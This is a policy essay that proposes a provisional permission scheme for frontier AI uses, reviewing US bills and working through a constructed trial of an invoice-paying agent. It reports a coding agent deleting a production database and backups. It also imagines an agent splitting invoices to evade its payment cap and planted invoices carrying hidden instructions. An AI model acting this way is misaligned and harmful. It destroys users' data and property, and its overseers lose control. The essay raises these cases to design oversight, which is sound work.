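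Rules made without evidence may target the wrong harms. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Predictions about harm have also been wrong. OpenAI found no strong evidence of the misuse it had feared from GPT-2. Some of the problems with GPT-4o came from the model's flattery and users' attachment to it.

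Each side has a point about a different kind of rule. If a reporting requirement turns out to be unnecessary, companies have wasted some work and lawmakers can repeal it. A mistaken ban does more harm, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before imposing one. This reasoning fails for catastrophic risks, because the decisive evidence might not arrive until the catastrophe happens.

Lawmakers can also set a deadline for learning from test results. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill under which Congress would have received a recommendation informed by federal testing within 360 days.

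### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before members of Congress in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. That clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Transformer describes a revised version that, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. The table uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the November outline of the SAFE AI Act and Transformer's account of all three proposals.

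| Bill | Power over release | Data duties | Time limits | Nearest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce can stop a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Frameworks, risk reports, incident reports and annual audits | 45 or 90 days for a stop order | Disclosure with an emergency brake |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Government evaluations | None reported | Full approval |
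| SAFE AI Act | Government can stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Frameworks, incident reports and government evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months | Disclosure with close inspection |

None of these proposals is a provisional category. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to Salvador's gates. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise an outside check on developers' work. Transformer reports that the bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would partly address the problem of consent by giving third parties a claim to compensation, though compensation can't help anyone who is killed. The 18-month wait is long for this technology. If METR's trend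 held, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed text. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft and became a bill seven weeks later, according to the blog post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

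Its time limits apply to the government. The Office of Rep. Trahan explains that a provisional order to stop or restrict a model expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and that the Commerce Secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. At a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. The restriction therefore ends unless the government supplies evidence, whereas in a provisional category, permission ends unless the developer does. This protects developers from a mistaken or politically motivated order, and each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. But it leaves the government with the same burden of proof that slowed the removal of Makena.

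The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines incidents better than the state laws do, because it counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model even if nobody gets hurt. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their models' expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risks. This is the closest the bill comes to stating a question for the evidence to answer. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no date on which a merely doubtful model would lose its permission.

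Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies here too. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. As training methods become more efficient, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below that threshold, which the regulator may raise but not lower.

Congress could not turn this bill into a good provisional scheme just by adding an end date to the permission. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents are so rare that a month of limited use reveals almost nothing about them, and the common failures it can measure would not normally meet the bill's definition.

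## How could a provisional category for frontier AI be designed?

The design below has a clause to address each main failure of the existing schemes. It permits one specific use of a model, such as paying invoices or running a company's servers, so an authority can withdraw permission for a risky use without shutting off the whole model. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction within companies between what an agent can technically do and what the organisation authorises it to do.

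### Which uses should get in?

The entry clause should admit a use only if its worst plausible harm during the pilot stays within a known limit and someone would notice that harm. Paying invoices can qualify, because a bank can cap the amounts and customers can see where their money went. Detailed help with dangerous viruses can't qualify, and neither can models with published weights, because a cap on the number of users would not contain the harm.

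Limiting the number of customers is not enough, because an agent can do serious damage before a supervisor can step in. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the agent also deleted backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The newsletter Savvymonk reports that the hosting company later found separate backups intact and now waits 48 hours before making a deletion permanent. For system administration, the entry clause should require a similar delay before any irreversible action takes effect.

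### What should the trial ask, and who checks the answers?

CED programmes without a specific question were hard to finish. Before access begins, the authority should publish a few questions, each with a measure and a threshold, and define everything it will count. Agreeing on definitions can take longer than lawmakers expect. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A "wrong payment" for one kind of agent should be easier to define than a "critical incident" for a whole industry.

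The data clause responds to two failures in robotaxi oversight. Companies reported crashes without mileage, and Cruise controlled the video that officials needed. The developer should have to record exposure, incidents, near misses and the model version from the first day, in logs that neither it nor the agent can alter, and a third party should analyse them. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to the agent. An agent may ask for more authority, and its behaviour may serve as evidence, but it cannot decide whether the evidence is sufficient or raise its own limits.

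The developer shouldn't choose the analyst either, because it could pick the most lenient one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, suggests that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, with the evaluators paid from a common industry fund. Random assignment would remove the incentive to please a client, but evaluators might still go easy on an industry that many of them hope to work in. Anthropic also suggests a cooling-off period before evaluators can take jobs in the industry.

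### How does access widen, and what suspends it?

Utah's acne pilot loosens supervision after a set number of patients, regardless of how well the software has performed. A better scale clause would cap users, permissions and autonomy separately, and raise each cap only by a recorded decision based on results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses this general idea, which it calls graduated autonomy. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) develops it for individual skills. An agent moves up a level in a skill only if it has shown competence and a person has authorised the change, but the system moves it down automatically when quality falls.

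Skills should be treated separately because competence at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. For example, an agent that reads server logs reliably may not be safe to trust with passwords. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit form of oversight to each of five sensitive kinds of action: transferring money, deleting data, handling credentials, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. For agents that run networks, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends a rollback plan and a period of observation after each change.

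Pauses between stages also leave time for repairs. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a dangerous technology that people may learn to make safe, though repairs become harder as it scales up. An adaptive cap still gives the best guarantee in this case, but it should reflect how quickly safeguards are improving as well as what the trial has revealed.

Stop rules specify observations that suspend access immediately, without anyone having to open a case. They address the problem seen with Makena, where evidence against a drug led only to more argument. The suspension should be narrow, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The rules should also state how access is restored. The Fable 5 directive had no such terms, and the government soon lifted it. Chatham House's *The US government’s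 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites this reversal as evidence of a volatile approach.

### When does permission end?

Under the exit clause, permission expires on a stated date unless the authority renews it. Germany's trial periods for health apps work in much the same way. The authority may grant one extension, because a good product can fail its trial through bad luck or slow recruitment. A second extension would risk letting trials continue indefinitely, as they have under coverage with evidence development (CED).

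The authority may also be late with its decision. If permission lapsed in the meantime, a developer that had delivered its data on time would suffer for the authority's backlog. If access widened automatically, an overworked authority would in effect approve every product it failed to review on time. The fairest default is probably to keep the product's current caps for up to 60 days, after which the developer can ask a court to order a decision.

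The developer should also accept cancellation terms at entry, as Bayer did for flubendiamide, but a published count, rather than the agency's opinion, should trigger cancellation. An appeal could then cover only whether the count is correct. It would have a 30-day limit, and the product would stay suspended in the meantime.

Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act both set the opposite default for emergency restrictions, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This default suits a product already in general use better than a trial whose developer has agreed to the terms.

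### Who pays if it goes wrong?

German insurers may never recover much of what insolvent app makers owe them. To avoid this problem, the money clause would require a third party to hold a deposit or insurance policy that victims can claim on even if the developer becomes insolvent. This would also encourage developers to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a company takes too little care if it couldn't pay for the damage it might cause. The paper examines whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion, and insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that. A pilot that meets the entry clause should need far less cover.

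The deposit could also cap the developer's liability. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that a company forfeit its bond for verified harm but owe nothing more if its agent stayed within its authorised limits. If the agent exceeded them, the company's liability would be uncapped. This would give companies a reason to join the scheme and obey its limits. By contrast, Anthropic argues in its framework that compliance with federal rules should not confer immunity or a safe harbour. A cap is acceptable only if the deposit covers the whole plausible loss, because otherwise third parties bear the rest. They would also bear the excess if the authority underestimated the worst case, which favours leaving liability uncapped.

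Study costs need a separate rule to protect small firms. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint could act as a "tollbooth" for startups unless someone decides who pays. A common fund could pay for the independent analysis and charge each developer according to its revenue. Each developer would still provide its own deposit, because sharing deposits would weaken its reason to be careful.

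### Which updates restart the clock?

The update clause should classify types of changes in advance so that the evidence stays tied to the current version. A developer could make security repairs at any time and would only have to log them. Retraining the model or adding a tool would send the agent back to the first stage, and a request for wider permission would require a new trial of that permission.

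Developers will argue over the boundary, so its definition matters. The June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act defines both a "material modification" and a "substantial modification", according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office. Measuring performance is a second safeguard when a change looks minor. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, automatically demotes an agent when an error measure exceeds its limit in tests or real use, for instance after a model upgrade.

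### A worked specification: an agent that pays invoices

AI agents already make payments. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) describes four major technical standards that emerged within a year, one of which had reportedly enabled over 150 million transactions. That figure measures exposure but not how often payments went wrong, which is the opposite of the gap in the robotaxi data.

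All the numbers in the following specification are constructed. A developer wants small firms to let its agent pay their suppliers, and each firm receives about 100 invoices a month. A serious error is a payment that goes to the wrong recipient or is wrong by more than $100. The authority publishes four questions:

1. Does the agent make fewer than one serious error in 20,000 payments?
2. Does it make no more serious errors than the firms' own staff?
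3. Can fraudsters fool it? Analysts send 500 fake invoices, some with hidden instructions to the agent, and it may pay no more than one.
4. Does it ever try to get round a limit? One confirmed attempt suspends its permission to pay.

The trial has three stages.

| Stage | Length and size | What the agent may do | Most that could go missing in a sudden failure | Serious errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
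| Shadow | 1 month, 300 firms, 30,000 invoices | Propose payments, which staff check and make | Nothing | 20 |
| Small payments | 2 months, 500 firms, 100,000 payments | Pay known suppliers up to $500 each and $2,000 a day per firm | $1 million | 12 |
| Larger payments | 3 months, 2,000 firms, 600,000 payments | Pay any supplier up to $5,000 each and $10,000 a day per firm | $20 million | 20 |

The caps and a payment delay limit how much money can be lost. The bank holds every payment for 24 hours, and an automatic check compares payments with invoices at least every 48 hours. If the agent started paying thieves, at most one day's payments would have left before the check caught it. In the last stage, the caps allow 2,000 payments a day of up to $10,000 each, so the developer deposits $20 million before the stage begins. Ordinary mistakes would cost much less, because the 21st serious error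 suspends the agent, and 21 payments of $5,000 come to $105,000.

The number of serious errors allowed in each stage is based on that stage's threshold. An agent with a true rate of one in 20,000 would make 30 serious errors on average in the last stage, and would make 20 or fewer by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. An agent with half that error rate would pass about 92 per cent of the time, and the extension is for good products that fail. The same reasoning allows 20 errors in the shadow stage, where the threshold is one in 1,000, and 12 in the middle stage, where it is one in 5,000.

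These calculations treat errors as independent, but one convincing fake invoice could fool the agent at 50 firms in a morning. The stop rule should count all 50 errors because each firm lost money, while an analyst estimating how often new frauds succeed should count them as one. The planted invoices help because they test the agent against attacks that may not have happened yet.

For the second question, 4,000 firms apply for the last stage, and a randomly chosen half of them wait three months. After the last payment, the analysts allow another month for suppliers to complain about missing money. The authority must then decide by the end of the eighth month. It may grant one extension of up to six months.

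#### A run that ends in conversion

The agent makes 11 serious errors in the shadow stage and 7 in the small-payment stage. It makes 14 in the 600,000 larger payments, while staff at the waiting firms make 41 in the same number of payments. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The agent pays one of the fake invoices and never tries to get round a limit.

The authority makes the permission permanent for payments of up to $5,000 and publishes the counts. If a million firms then used the agent, it would still misdirect about 2,300 payments a month, compared with about 6,800 if staff made the payments. Fraudsters would also have more reason to study it, so the logs and stop rules should remain. The trial provides no evidence about payments of $50,000, so those need their own stage.

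#### A run that ends in withdrawal

A second developer's agent makes 9 serious errors in the shadow stage and 8 in the next, so it passes both. In the sixth week of larger payments, the analysts find that it has split 23 invoices for more than $5,000 into smaller payments under the cap. Every supplier got the right amount, so nobody complained. The agent loses its permission to pay and goes back to proposing payments for staff to make.

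The developer finds that its training rewarded the agent for paying on time, so it retrains the model. Retraining restarts the clock and uses up the extension. The new version passes the shadow stage but is suspended again six weeks into small payments, when it makes its 13th serious error. The deposit covers those 13 payments, which total at most $6,500.

The developer appeals, arguing that four of the errors came from its customers' outdated supplier records. The definition published at the start counts a payment to the wrong recipient whatever the cause, so the reviewer rejects the appeal within 30 days and the permission lapses. That may be harsh, but the developer could have asked for an exception before the trial. It can apply again with a new model. In the meantime, its customers keep a tool that prepares payments, which should reduce the pressure to restore the old permission.

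### Would regulators have the staff and access?

An authority with few engineers can't investigate every agent. This design reduces its work because outside analysts do the counting and a numerical threshold triggers most suspensions. Lawmakers are already considering two ways to supply the expertise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. The White House's AI task force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

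Hiring evaluators may be difficult because, as Anthropic's framework acknowledges, a mature independent evaluation industry does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a government-run assessor could be faster and more independent while there are so few frontier labs. Either way, some decisions need technical judgement and can't be made by counting alone. For example, someone had to recognise that splitting an invoice was an evasion rather than an odd way of paying.

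### Would developers leave, or keep their models to themselves?

The permission would apply to use within the country, so a developer couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters abroad. A bank could refuse to connect any agent that lacked permission, including one made abroad. Regulators would find it harder to get evidence from other countries. For its TEMPO pilot, the FDA accepts only US-based manufacturers that keep the required device records at a registered US facility, partly so that it can inspect them. An AI authority could likewise require developers to store trial logs locally. It still couldn't protect people at home from a foreign criminal who uses a model that another country permits.

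Internal use is a more serious gap. *Certified Safe* lists unauthorised deployment, including by developers internally, among the main challenges for any approval scheme. A developer that finds the trial too burdensome could keep the model for its own research, where no customer would report a problem. The category could therefore also cover high-risk internal uses, with use on the company's own systems as the first stage.

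There is some support for going that far. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for mandatory, independent audits. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before both kinds of deployment. Anthropic's framework is narrower and would have developers' public risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than those they sell. Internal use would still be hard to observe under any of these proposals. An inspector who doesn't know that a model exists can't ask for its logs, so enforcement would depend heavily on employees willing to report such models.

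### Would secrecy prevent public review?

Outsiders can't judge a trial if the government classifies the questions and the company redacts the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model evaluations.

Most of what the public needs to review is not dangerous, so an authority could publish the questions, counts and reasons for its decision while withholding working attack methods. For the withheld material, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with the regulator in confidence, and that an adjudicator settle disputes about what to leave out. Anthropic proposes that the independent evaluator comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified.

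Some details do help attackers, however. A fraudster who knows that the agent pays known suppliers up to $500 without approval will impersonate a known supplier and ask for $499. A threshold for hacking ability may itself reveal something about a country's defences. Officials with the legal power to classify the results could also do so despite a published rule, so the public would sometimes have to trust an adjudicator whose reasons it can't read.

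### Would the model be out of date before the trial ended?

The invoice trial takes up to eight months, and a developer may release two or three new models in that time. Because the permission covers a use rather than a particular model, it could be extended to a new model after a shorter check. Once 2,000 firms are enrolled, they receive 200,000 invoices a month. The new model could propose payments for 30,000 of these in under five days while the old model still made the payments. It could then make 100,000 small payments over a month at 1,000 randomly chosen firms. The other 1,000 firms would keep using the old model, so the two could be compared directly. The check would take about five weeks.

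But the shorter check is weaker, because it can only rule out a serious error rate of one in 5,000 or higher, while the first model had to beat one in 20,000. If the authority let the new model make larger payments on that basis, it would be assuming that the two models were somewhat similar. That assumption is riskiest when the new model is much more capable, because it may find ways round the controls that the old one never tried. The authority could keep the $500 cap until the new model had completed the final stage, but a developer that replaced its models every three months would then never get past the cap.

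### Which clauses need a new law?

Contracts could enforce some of a provisional category's conditions. Some payment systems let developers write spending and speed limits directly into code, as Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* explains for digital currencies. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes digital certificates that set conditions on a deployment, such as extra logging or a human veto. Insurers and purchasing systems could check these certificates automatically. A hospital or government department could refuse to buy an agent without a current certificate, so an expired certificate would block the sale without a regulator having to act.

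| Clause | What contracts, insurance or procurement could do | What needs legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Buyers and payment networks refuse agents without permission | Stopping use outside those networks |
| Questions and data | Buyers require published measures and logs | Access to records held by people who signed no contract |
| Scale and stop rules | Banks enforce caps and cut off payments | Suspending an agent at every provider at once |
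| Exit | Certificates expire; arbitrators hear disputes | Court deadlines and binding cancellation terms for a public permission |
| Money | Buyers require a deposit or insurance | Compulsory cover, and priority for victims in insolvency |
| Updates | Sellers must announce and retest changes | One definition for the whole market |
| Internal use | Insurers ask about it | A right to inspect |

A contract's main limit is that it binds only those who sign it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it is unclear whether the customer, the developer, the payment provider or the merchant bears the loss if an agent pays the wrong person. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, suggests that regulators might borrow from Britain's rules on payment fraud, under which the sender's payment provider must usually reimburse the victim. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the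 loss?* notes that the British government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents.

Sandbox laws might provide a partial legal basis. The European Union's proposed rules for AI sandboxes would require an agreed plan for each participant, covering objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards. But they would admit only systems not yet on the market, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), so they suit the shadow stage better than the later ones. The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) proposes supervised deployment of AI products that existing regulation hinders. A government can offer to relax a rule in return for evidence only if the rule exists, and many uses of frontier AI have no such rule.
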